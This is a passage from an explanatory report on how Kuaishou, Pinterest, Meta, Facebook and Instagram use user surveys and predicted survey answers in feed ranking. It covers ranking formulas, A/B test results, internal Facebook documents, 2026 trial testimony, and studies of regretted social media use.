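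Kuaishou was worried about a different problem. Its ranking model learns continuously from behaviour, and with fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, the survey signal could easily get lost. Its system, EASQ, therefore gives survey answers their own set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique familiar from language models, which adds a small correction to a large grid of numbers W₀:

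output = W₀x + BAx

Here x describes the user and the video, and A and B are two narrow grids. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while A and B could hold 16,000 between them. Only behaviour updates W₀, and only survey answers train A and B. Survey answers also train some dedicated expert networks. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, removing LoRA reduced performance the most.

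The main model still has to learn from the survey path, because only the main model's prediction ranks the videos. For this, Kuaishou adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training chatbots on pairs of replies when people have said which they prefer. In Kuaishou's version, a is a video with a better survey answer and b is one with a worse answer:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − log(π(b) / π_ref(b))])

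π is the main model's output for a video, π_ref is the survey network's output, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Kuaishou sets to 0.1. Training minimizes the loss, which shrinks as the main model scores a further above b, relative to the gap between the survey network's scores for them. Ordinary DPO compares the model with a frozen earlier copy of itself. Kuaishou uses the survey network instead because it keeps learning, while a frozen copy would soon be out of date as viewers' tastes change.

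On past data, EASQ ranked a video with a better survey answer first more often than Kuaishou's reconstruction of Google's satisfaction predictor did (47.7% versus 44.6% in one part of the app and 51.1% versus 44.9% in another). In a seven-day live test on 5.1% of traffic, satisfied answers were 0.93% higher in one part and 0.53% higher in the other with EASQ than with the existing ranking. Dissatisfied answers were 0.65% and 1.13% lower, and time in the app was 0.40% and 0.34% higher. However, EASQ's training formula has no weights for nonresponse, and the rate of positive and negative answers to the questionnaire rose by 1.6% to 1.7%. If more people were responding, the respondents in the two groups may have differed slightly, which could account for some of the change in satisfaction.

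Pinterest collected many opinions about the same items. In December 2025 it described a model trained on 5,000 images, each with at least ten ratings of how visually pleasing it was. A single rating depends a lot on the person who gave it, who may be generous or in a bad mood, and averaging reduces this noise. If individual ratings of an image have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.3. The model is pairwise, meaning that it learns which of two images should score higher instead of predicting an exact score. That avoids some of the trouble with top-heavy scales, since an image averaging 4.6 still ranks above one averaging 4.3. However, an average ignores differences in taste. This matters less for whether a photo is attractive than for whether a cycling video matches someone's interests, so Pinterest's approach would be a poor substitute for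 UTIS.

### How accurate the predictions are

Companies tend to publish improvements over their previous system, which makes it hard to tell how accurate the predictions are in absolute terms. The most useful public figure comes from the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, where one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, with better results in certain cases. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the response with the higher prediction also has the higher actual answer in only about 56% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Such a model can still be useful across millions of rankings, but it is poor at predicting what one person will think of one video.

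Meta appears to do better. The reconstructed counts above give a correlation of about 0.14 for the earlier rules and 0.41 for UTIS. The comparison is rough because Meta reduced its five-point answers to two categories and may have asked an easier question. Some of the 0.41 could also come from predicting which users give high ratings, which wouldn't help with ranking.

Part of the error comes from people's inconsistent answers. A viewer who gives a video four stars on the train might give it three at home. If asking the same people twice produced answers that correlated at only 0.5, a model that predicted everyone's settled opinion perfectly would still correlate at only about 0.7 with a single answer. Platforms could measure this inconsistency by repeating some questions, and so learn how much their models could still improve.

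A single correlation also hides differences between kinds of content. Several platforms at the workshop said that the same model's performance varied by subject, for instance between cats and politics, and by user. A model with an overall correlation of 0.2 could be fairly good at predicting reactions to cat videos and nearly useless for political posts. The participants suggested running extra surveys where a model does badly, which would mean surveying some users, or asking about some subjects, more often than others instead of sampling uniformly at random.

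## How predicted answers enter the ranking score, and the test of return visits

Once a platform has a predicted answer for every video, it can add a survey term to the ranking score, next to the terms for likes and comments:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + … + wₛ × P(good survey answer)

If wₛ is close to zero, the survey has almost no effect on the feed, however good the question and the model are. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed method for setting such weights, even when they only want to maximise retention. With hundreds of terms in the score, nobody can run enough large, long experiments to compare every combination. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but biased, because users and sessions differ in ways the platform can't observe. A company can therefore test only a few weights, and how much the survey counts depends on the metric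 it uses to compare them.

### Four levels of objective

Survey answers can serve at any of the four levels in Cunningham and colleagues' hierarchy of objectives:

| Level | What the company does with the measure | Usual metrics | A survey version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Tracks it over time | Daily users, revenue | Average satisfaction of all users |
| Team goal | Compares users with a holdout after 6 to 12 months | Change in daily users or views | Change in satisfaction against the holdout |
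| Launch test | Decides after one or two weeks whether to release a change | Change in clicks or views | Change in satisfied answers |
| Ranking score | Orders the items in a feed | Predicted clicks | Predicted survey answers |

A company that puts survey answers only in the bottom row may change very little. Suppose a team tries four weights for its survey term and gets these invented results:

| Survey weight | Satisfied answers | Sessions per 100 users |
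|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 63% | 1,002 |
| 2 | 65% | 1,001 |
| 4 | 68% | 995 |

If sessions decide the launch, the survey will affect the ranking only as far as it helps retention. The team will then choose a weight of 1 and forgo five of the eight points of extra satisfaction available. If every positive weight had reduced sessions, the team would have dropped the survey term.

Companies also apply the same test to the parts of the product outside the ranking score. An essay on Progressive Hub about integrity teams, the staff who deal with problems such as spam and abuse, compares product development to a search in which engineers change a setting slightly, check whether growth went up, and keep the change if it did. Over the years, this shapes the features as well as the ranking. A survey term might rank tedious videos lower while a separate team launches a notification that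 brings people back to watch more of them.

Measures at the top of the hierarchy have much wider effects. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube used its company metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, from staff pay to the recommendation system. YouTube was then introducing a metric called "quality watch time", but had not yet decided how it would work.

### A survey question that predicts return visits

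A company can avoid a conflict between its survey term and its launch test by finding a question whose answers predict retention. Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question about coming back for similar posts for this purpose, and they call it Retentive Relevance. They compared it with the two existing questions on a large platform's video feed, in 18 countries, between December 2024 and January 2025:

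| Measure | What it asks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the user is to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" | 63,708 |
| Interest matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth your time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

The three surveys ran separately under the same conditions. They appeared after random videos, including ones people had skipped, so they could reach the viewers whom Kuaishou's survey misses. The researchers weighted the answers for nonresponse, using people's age, region, activity and time on the platform.

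The team first checked that people understood the new question. In interviews with eight users, seven could consistently tell it apart from the other two. Its answers correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest matching, so the three questions overlap but are not interchangeable. These correlations require people who answered more than one survey, and the paper doesn't give their number. The answers were also only weakly related to likes, shares and other behaviour. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, was below 0.15 for every signal.

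The main test was whether an answer helped to predict if someone would come back the next day. To count as returning, a person had to watch more videos than the least active 5% of active users, which excludes people who opened the app by accident. The baseline model used 28 days of past behaviour, the current day's activity, details of the video, and the user's age group and time on the platform. The researchers then added one survey answer at a time:

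| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| With interest matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Retentive Relevance clearly improved predictions of who would return, especially for people whose past behaviour gave the model little information. Among them, a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. "Worth your time" did not improve the predictions, and the small gain from interest matching was not statistically significant.

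As expected, people who say they will return are more likely to do so. But their answers partly reflect their own habits and plans rather than the video. Someone about to board a long flight may answer "unlikely" after a video they loved, and someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" after a dull one. The model's data on past behaviour includes the morning habit but not the flight. Knowing about either can help predict who will return, but it doesn't help rank videos.

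### Boosts and demotions

To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the answer for any user and video. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative. They left out neutral answers because including them had made the model worse at separating the two groups. The model's inputs include the platform's existing predictions of engagement, past interactions, details of the video and signs of negative feedback.

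Using predicted answers loses much of the information in the survey. The rise from 78% to 83% came from people's real answers, which the platform lacks for almost every view. A predicted answer is based only on what the platform already knows about the user and the video, so the effect on a live feed is likely to be much smaller than the offline result suggests.

The predicted probability of a positive answer, p, changes a video's ranking score only if it is high or low enough:

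final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p > 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, otherwise 0

The platform can tune α and β, and the paper doesn't give their values. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, and three invented base scores, the calculation looks like this:

| p | Base score | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
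| 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.30) = −0.04 | 0.50 |

The adjustments reverse the order of the three videos. A video at 0.99 would get the same boost as the one at 0.80, while one at 0.75 would get no boost. Demotions instead start near zero and grow as p falls.

The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would get a positive answer. For the lower threshold they aimed for 60% negative answers, so about two in five demotions would be mistakes. The penalty starts small, which limits the damage. In this example, a video at 0.37 loses only 0.005. Not adjusting scores in the middle range is also sensible, since most survey predictions are uncertain.

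In a 14-day A/B test, the new score improved every measure that the paper lists:

| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | ±0.095 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | ±0.039 |

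The units are unclear. The text and the table's caption give these changes in percentage points, while the column heading gives them as percent change. Percent is more likely for sessions, since they are a count, not a share. If the average person had 100 sessions in the two weeks, a rise of 0.030% would be one extra session for every 33 people. A platform with a billion users would gain 30 million sessions, but no individual would notice. The margin of error also allows for a true effect close to zero, and the table includes only statistically significant results, which tends to make effects look larger than they are.

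The falls in complaints are larger relative to their margins and are better evidence that people disliked fewer of the videos they saw. Meta and Kuaishou reported survey answers from their tests of UTIS and EASQ, but this paper reports none from its live test. It doesn't show whether people found more of the videos worth their time, or even whether more people said they would return for similar ones.

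### Whether return visits show value

A critic could say that a question chosen because it predicts return visits is just an engagement metric in survey form. People answering the Retentive Relevance question predict whether they will return, without saying whether they approve of doing so. Someone who has tried three times to give up late-night scrolling can honestly answer "very likely" and still wish they could stop.

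Choosing survey questions by how well they predict return visits can eliminate useful ones. Suppose a platform tests twenty questions and keeps the best predictor. If people who regret last night's session usually come back anyway, a question about regret will predict poorly and the platform will discard it. Yet a survey could reveal something about those people that usage figures don't show. The "worth your time" question also looks useless by this standard, but Cunningham and colleagues report that adding its predicted answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation on Facebook by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020.

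Companies also want return visits for reasons unrelated to users' benefit. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper about Pinterest's recommendations, calls retention a critical objective because sustained engagement typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. The system it describes improved long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users by drawing on what people revisit. If retention is the only test, a platform has little reason to keep surveying users once a behavioural signal predicts retention better than their answers do.

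Meta replies that people return to things they value. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, made this argument in February 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles over whether Meta's platforms deliberately addict and harm children. When Meta's own lawyer asked about the company's incentives, Zuckerberg wondered why people having a bad experience would "keep using the product" (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). He also said he believed in the "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable to them (Huamani and Ortutay, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*, 2026). When the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also tend to use something more if it's addictive, Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that," and added that it didn't apply here.

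Lanier's question is about a gap in the argument. Even if people always use valuable things more, the things they use more aren't necessarily valuable. They may return out of habit, or because their friends organise everything in a Facebook group. In a 2018 post that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Zuckerberg acknowledged a similar gap. He wrote that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows tend to get more engagement, even from people who "tell us afterwards they don't like the content." That remark is about engagement with single posts, and people might still leave a platform that showed them too many of these. But it shows Meta knew that people could use things they didn't approve of.

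Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg, in a deposition for a separate New Mexico case, conceded that time spent had been a major goal but said Meta had focused on other metrics for most of the past ten years. But Lanier showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. According to the Daily Journal, Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. Return visits are probably a better proxy, since a person has to decide to open the app again, but people can also open it out of habit.

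Retentive Relevance is still a reasonable way to improve a feed without losing users, as long as nobody treats it as independent evidence that users benefit. Its answers correlate fairly strongly with "worth your time", and complaints fell when the platform used it. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that one-day predictions and a 14-day test can't establish effects on users' longer-run value, and that the question covers a single video instead of a whole session. They state in the paper's ethics checklist that they discuss the risk of optimising for retention at the expense of wellbeing, but the discussion section contains no such passage.

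### Short-run losses and long-run gains

The platforms' argument is more convincing over months than over days. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensationalist, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. According to an account by Goodrow that Cunningham and colleagues cite, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. In its own 2021 post, YouTube reported only the increase, which it put at 0.5% over two and a half months. If YouTube had judged the change by watch time in a standard launch test of one or two weeks, it might well have abandoned it.

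Facebook saw the same pattern in reverse when it removed some quality terms from the ranking score for a random group of users. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active overall than other users.

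One plausible explanation is that bad content immediately raises use per visit but gradually reduces the number of visits. Suppose clickbait adds 1% to the number of posts people view per visit, but disappointment cuts visits by a further 0.1% each week. Total views are still about 0.8% higher after two weeks, but the gain disappears after about ten weeks, and after a year total views are about 4% lower. Clickbait would therefore look beneficial in a two-week test but harmful in a six-month holdout.

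These two experiments changed quality scores rather than predicted survey answers. Quality scores come from raters, classifiers or fixed rules. Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although the result depended on the survey's wording and the definition of retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in 2024, and a 14-day test is too short to provide it. A platform could test this by keeping, for a year or two, a holdout group whose ranking omits the survey term.

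Even a two-year holdout can't settle Lanier's question, because it still measures how much people use the product. It would correctly penalise a feed that slowly drives people away. But a feed that slowly builds a habit people regret will show better retention after two years than after two weeks.

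## Facebook's use of surveys when answers and growth disagreed

Facebook has several times had to choose between what users said in surveys and how much they used the site. Outsiders know about some of those choices because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, shared more than 1,300 internal documents, which reached Congress and journalists in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, has since made many of them public in redacted form. Most are notes that staff wrote for colleagues, so they are better evidence of what a team measured than of why executives made their decisions.

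### Points for "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook users were liking, commenting and resharing less, and for years they had been writing fewer posts of their own. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, staff feared that people might eventually leave. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for wellbeing than interacting with people, and he warned that time on Facebook would probably fall. Internally, staff also described the change as a way to reverse the decline in engagement.

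To measure MSI, Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points. Staff had just over a month to settle the values, which Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported for CNN:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies.) Facebook could then multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment needed at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so "only an idiot would believe this" would qualify but "I'm so sorry" would be too short.

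To help set these point values, Facebook asked over 69,000 people in five countries "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive." The answers suggested that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Staff also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts people would write as a result. The points reflected both what people found meaningful and what kept them posting.

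The final scale doesn't match the survey results well. If interactions between friends counted in full, a stranger's long comment would get 30 × 0.3 = 9 points and a friend's like only 1. A reshare with no added text was worth five likes, even though many people had a low opinion of reshares.

The survey also covered only feedback. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, pointed out to Metz that the document didn't mention asking people about the posts themselves. A new parent may value long comments on a baby photo, but that doesn't mean an article with thousands of long comments from strangers is good for the people who see it in their feeds.

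The change worked at first by Facebook's usual measures. In August 2018 tests, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, while time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But by early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were long enough, they would earn as many points as 480,000 likes from the same people. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching a wide audience, and Peretti wrote that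 staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher investigated his complaint that November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended far beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation, and a divisive subject can attract both clicks and angry comments.

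Political parties gave Facebook a similar account. In an internal report in April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own attacks, but the researchers heard comparable complaints from Taiwan and India.

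Facebook defended MSI in a memo about the expected news coverage, saying that research had heavily driven the change, that US polarisation began rising decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in some countries where social media use is high. Those are good arguments against calling Facebook the main cause of polarisation, but they don't address whether parties had changed what they posted.

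One fix that Facebook's staff proposed was to remove "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that were likely to collect comments and reshares as people passed them on. Early tests on political and health posts showed that reducing the boost also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. Afterwards she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A fall in MSI, which Facebook had introduced two years earlier in the name of wellbeing, was now a reason to reject a change meant to make the feed less harmful.

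Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook had given emoji reactions, including the angry face, extra weight in ranking posts. The company later cut the angry face to 1.5 points and, in 2020, to zero. Staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so the final value partly reflects public relations. Meta says a predicted angry reaction now moves a post down the feed.

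### What users said about the new feed

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. The comparisons with a holdout group, mentioned earlier, were more favourable to the company. They showed 0.5% more people at the highest level of satisfaction and no difference in wellbeing among 100,000 people. The gain in satisfaction is tiny. If 20% of users had been at the top level before, it would bring the figure to 20.1%.

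Cunningham and colleagues cite another internal document, from 2019, on the effects of the switch to MSI. Even with large samples, the differences in users' satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people important to them were insignificant or barely significant. The last result is the most awkward because the stated purpose of the change was to bring users closer to the people who matter to them.

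The summer surveys and the holdout results can both be right. If publishers respond to the new ranking by writing angrier posts, those posts reach the holdout group too. Both feeds can then get worse while the difference between them stays close to zero, and only a question about change over time would detect the decline. Users may instead have disliked having their feed rearranged, as iGoogle's users did for a while. Facebook could have distinguished these explanations by tracking answers in the holdout group, whose ranking had stayed the same. If satisfaction fell there too, the posts were a more likely cause than the rearrangement.

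### "Worth your time"

The MSI surveys had asked about feedback, but in 2019 Facebook began asking about the posts themselves. Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019) explained in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* that the company surveyed people about which posts were worth their time and in May began to favour links it predicted they would find worthwhile. It added photos and videos in August. At the same time it asked people to name their closest friends, and looked for patterns in the answers, such as appearing in the same photos, to help it recognise other users' close friends. In July 2020 it also began using surveys about unwanted content, to show people less of what they would find inappropriate or not to their taste.

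In April 2021 Gupta announced that Facebook would survey users again, asking which posts they found inspirational and which topics they wanted more or less of. Facebook would also look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they would rather not see, because users were complaining about too much politics.

Facebook predicted whether someone would find a link worthwhile by combining signals it had learned from the survey with the post's type, source and engagement. A long comment thread could therefore still help a post through the survey term. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms That Control*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal launch note for political posts titled "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time".

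The question nevertheless had its clearest reported effect in politics. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Election Law Blog, surveys showed that users were tired of strife, and Facebook began to favor political and health posts that people considered worth their time over ones that "merely riled them up". In the 15-day test in 2020, this approach cut views of misinformation by 12%.

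The question doesn't mention accuracy, so the result may mean that people find false posts less worthwhile even without being asked whether they are true. But falsehoods were unusually common among heavily reshared posts, so any new ranking term that gave resharing less influence would have reduced them. A comparison with a feed that only lowered the weight on reshares would show how much the survey contributed. In 2021 Facebook stopped giving political posts any weight for predicted comments and shares.

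Some behavioural signals usefully supplemented surveys. Gupta had also announced a more prominent X for hiding posts. In a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues describe, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when Facebook used signals such as the X to predict dislikes and factored those predictions into ranking, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

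### "Good for the world" and "bad for the world"

The clearest conflict between survey answers and growth came in 2020, when Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Widely seen posts were more likely than average to be considered "bad for the world", especially the top one or two per cent by reach. The finding alarmed some employees, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times report based on interviews and internal documents.

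A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team wrote in its summary that "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and that it tried another approach for this reason. In a second experiment, the team demoted more posts, but each less strongly. Objectionable posts stayed more visible than in the first experiment, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

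Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 views are of posts the model rates most likely to be bad for the world. Halving the reach of those posts removes 50 of the 100 views. If the company instead cuts reach by 10% across a wider set of posts that includes them and gets 300 views, it removes 30 views, but only 10 from the worst group, so 90 of those 100 views remain.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. He also said that the people talking to the Times had no authority over such decisions. His statement does not rule out usage as one reason among several, and the team wrote in its own summary that it was trying again because sessions had fallen.

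The quoted summary does not include two reasonable arguments for a weaker demotion. One is that predictions of an individual's answer are often wrong, and a stronger demotion makes each mistake more harmful. The other is that users may call a post bad for the world because they disagree with its politics.

It is also unclear whether sessions would have kept falling or recovered within months, as YouTube's watch time did after the site demoted tabloid-style videos.

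### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Instagram's 2021 survey of 22 kinds of bad experience, described earlier, was called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). It grew out of work by Arturo Bejar, a Facebook engineering director from 2009 to 2015 who returned in 2019 to help Instagram.

In written Senate testimony, Bejar (2023) said his earlier team had learned from teenagers who reported posts that, in half of the cases the teenagers considered most intense, the content looked harmless to outside observers. A photo of a party, for instance, may hurt only the classmate who wasn't invited. The team also concluded that the best way to judge a help feature was to ask people, "Did you get help with what you needed?" Bejar testified that when he came back to Facebook, nobody on the safety team he joined knew of this work.

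Bejar wanted Instagram to set goals based on the harm users reported. In an interview for Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, he said teams would put such goals in their plans, but "those goals would disappear" when senior executives reviewed them. Because the company was run on data, he decided it needed a careful study. In notes on the documents he gave to senators, Bejar (2023) wrote that Instagram did not adopt all his recommendations for regular measurement and goals, but provided more resources, which led to BEEF.

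The staff presentation that became a court exhibit supports part of this account. Meta collected the answers between 27 June and 8 July 2021 to get a consistent picture of bad experiences that would let Instagram "track our progress each half", meaning every six months. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a campaign group's reading of the unsealed documents, gives the number of users surveyed as almost 240,000. If all of them answered about five of the 22 experiences, each experience had around 55,000 answers, enough that chance alone would move an overall percentage by less than half a point. Mosseri's objection that self-reports are "notoriously problematic" therefore has to rest on memory, wording or who responded rather than sample size.

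Meta soon stopped running the BEEF survey and later laid off most of the people who had worked on it, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article. The layoffs came during what Zuckerberg called a "year of efficiency", so they are weak evidence that the company targeted this team in particular. Ending the survey matters more here because, without a second round that asked the same questions in the same way, Instagram could not use BEEF to tell whether its later changes had helped.

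### Testimony in Oakland

Bejar's account became evidence again in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland. The states accuse the company of designing features to addict children and of hiding the harm. Meta could face penalties of up to €970 million and orders to change its platforms, according to The Irish Times' *Ex-Meta staffer testifies daughter, 14, was prey on Instagram* (2026).

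In *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, Ortutay (2026) reported that Bejar told jurors Meta consistently put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Meta rejects the states' claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety. Bejar's statement is a former employee's judgement of the company's motives. The BEEF presentation is stronger evidence of what Meta knew, because staff wrote it for internal use two years before the states sued.

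A week into the trial, Mosseri testified that it was "news to me" that Instagram employees had limited his exposure to data on teen safety (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me' that Instagram employees limited his*). These reports come from the first eight days of a trial expected to last about six weeks, so they describe evidence and allegations, not court findings. If employees did keep such data from him, even a well-designed survey would have had little chance of influencing his decisions.

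## Measuring regretted use

A person who regrets an evening on TikTok believes that some other use of the evening would have been better. A low satisfaction rating doesn't imply this, since someone waiting for a bus may find a video dull and still have had nothing better to do. Cho, Choi and colleagues, in *Reflect, not Regret*, a 2021 study of phone users in South Korea, borrow their definition from economics. If x_A is the reward a person got from using an app and x_B is the best reward they think they could have had from doing something else, they feel regret when

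x_B > x_A

Suppose a student gets 6 units of enjoyment from half an hour of comedy clips. On a rainy Sunday, the best alternative is worth 4, so the student doesn't regret watching. The night before an exam, sleep is worth 9, so the student does regret it, even though the clips deserve the same star rating both times. To reduce this kind of regret, a platform would have to make it easier to stop watching, because finding funnier clips wouldn't help much.

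People can also regret how they came to do something, even if it turned out well. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls this process regret, as opposed to outcome regret. Someone may feel it after watching an hour of good videos without having decided to.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about a video, a session or a habit. A person may not regret any single time they checked Instagram today but still regret checking it forty times a day. Guo and colleagues cite a classic finding that people regret their actions more in the short term and their inaction more in the long term. A survey at the end of a session should therefore detect regret about staying up too late much more easily than regret about never having learned the piano.

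### Regretted sessions

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small studies in which a phone app asks people about sessions soon afterwards. Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, logged 86,402 app uses by 45 American adults over two weeks. After some of these uses, as the app closed, the researchers asked how much people felt they had spent their time on something meaningful. On a seven-point scale, browsing social media without interacting scored 0.67 points lower than getting things done, and use out of habit scored 0.68 lower than use for a specific purpose. The researchers' model adds these effects together, so it predicts that someone who opens Instagram out of habit and just scrolls would rate it about 1.35 points lower than someone who opens a banking app to check their balance.

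People also seemed to lose their purpose during use. They had a specific goal in 65.6% of the uses sampled at the start but only 51.4% of those sampled in the middle. Part of this drop may come from the sampling, because the app asked the middle question only after at least 15 seconds and so missed quick uses with a specific goal, such as checking the weather.

Cho and colleagues asked 29 Koreans aged 19 to 27 about regret directly. They divided Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and the Korean messenger KakaoTalk into 43 features. After a sampled session, their app showed a timeline of the features the person had used, and the person tapped the ones they regretted. Participants answered 95.8% of these prompts, while platforms get answers to about 2% of their survey prompts. Nonresponse is therefore a much smaller problem in this study, although its participants are not a representative sample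 of other users.

Participants regretted at least part of 26.5% of the 4,069 sessions they answered about, and all of 10.6%. The share regretted at least in part was 41.9% for Instagram, 33.2% for Facebook, 22.0% for YouTube and 18.1% for KakaoTalk. Within each app, participants generally regretted viewing things more than messaging, searching or posting. They regretted Instagram stories more often than ordinary posts, even though both come from accounts they follow. Stories disappear after 24 hours, and participants described an urge to tap on them before they were gone.

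Guo and colleagues followed 17 Android users in the United States for a week in 2024. When participants opened an app in a sampled session, they had to say why, and the phone then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 pm, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated how much they agreed that they regretted each session. They regretted sessions without a specific goal the most. The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 34,313 social media screenshots by activity, and its labels matched those of human coders about 79% of the time. Participants regretted viewing recommended content and comment threads more than viewing posts from accounts they followed, and they regretted messaging and searching the least.

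The screenshots made it possible to check what happened when people opened an app to talk to someone and got distracted:

| Stated intention | What the person did | Sessions | Average regret (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate | Only communicated | 46 | 2.87 |
| Communicate | Did other things too | 90 | 3.02 |
| Browse social media | Any activity | 181 | 3.95 |

Distraction was common but added only 0.15 points of regret. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. The study collected ratings of 1,445 social media sessions over a week from 21 people, mostly undergraduates. Regret correlated at 0.48 with having spent more time than intended and at only 0.20 with the session's length. When the researchers put both into one model, the effect of length fell by half, while the effect of overrunning barely changed.

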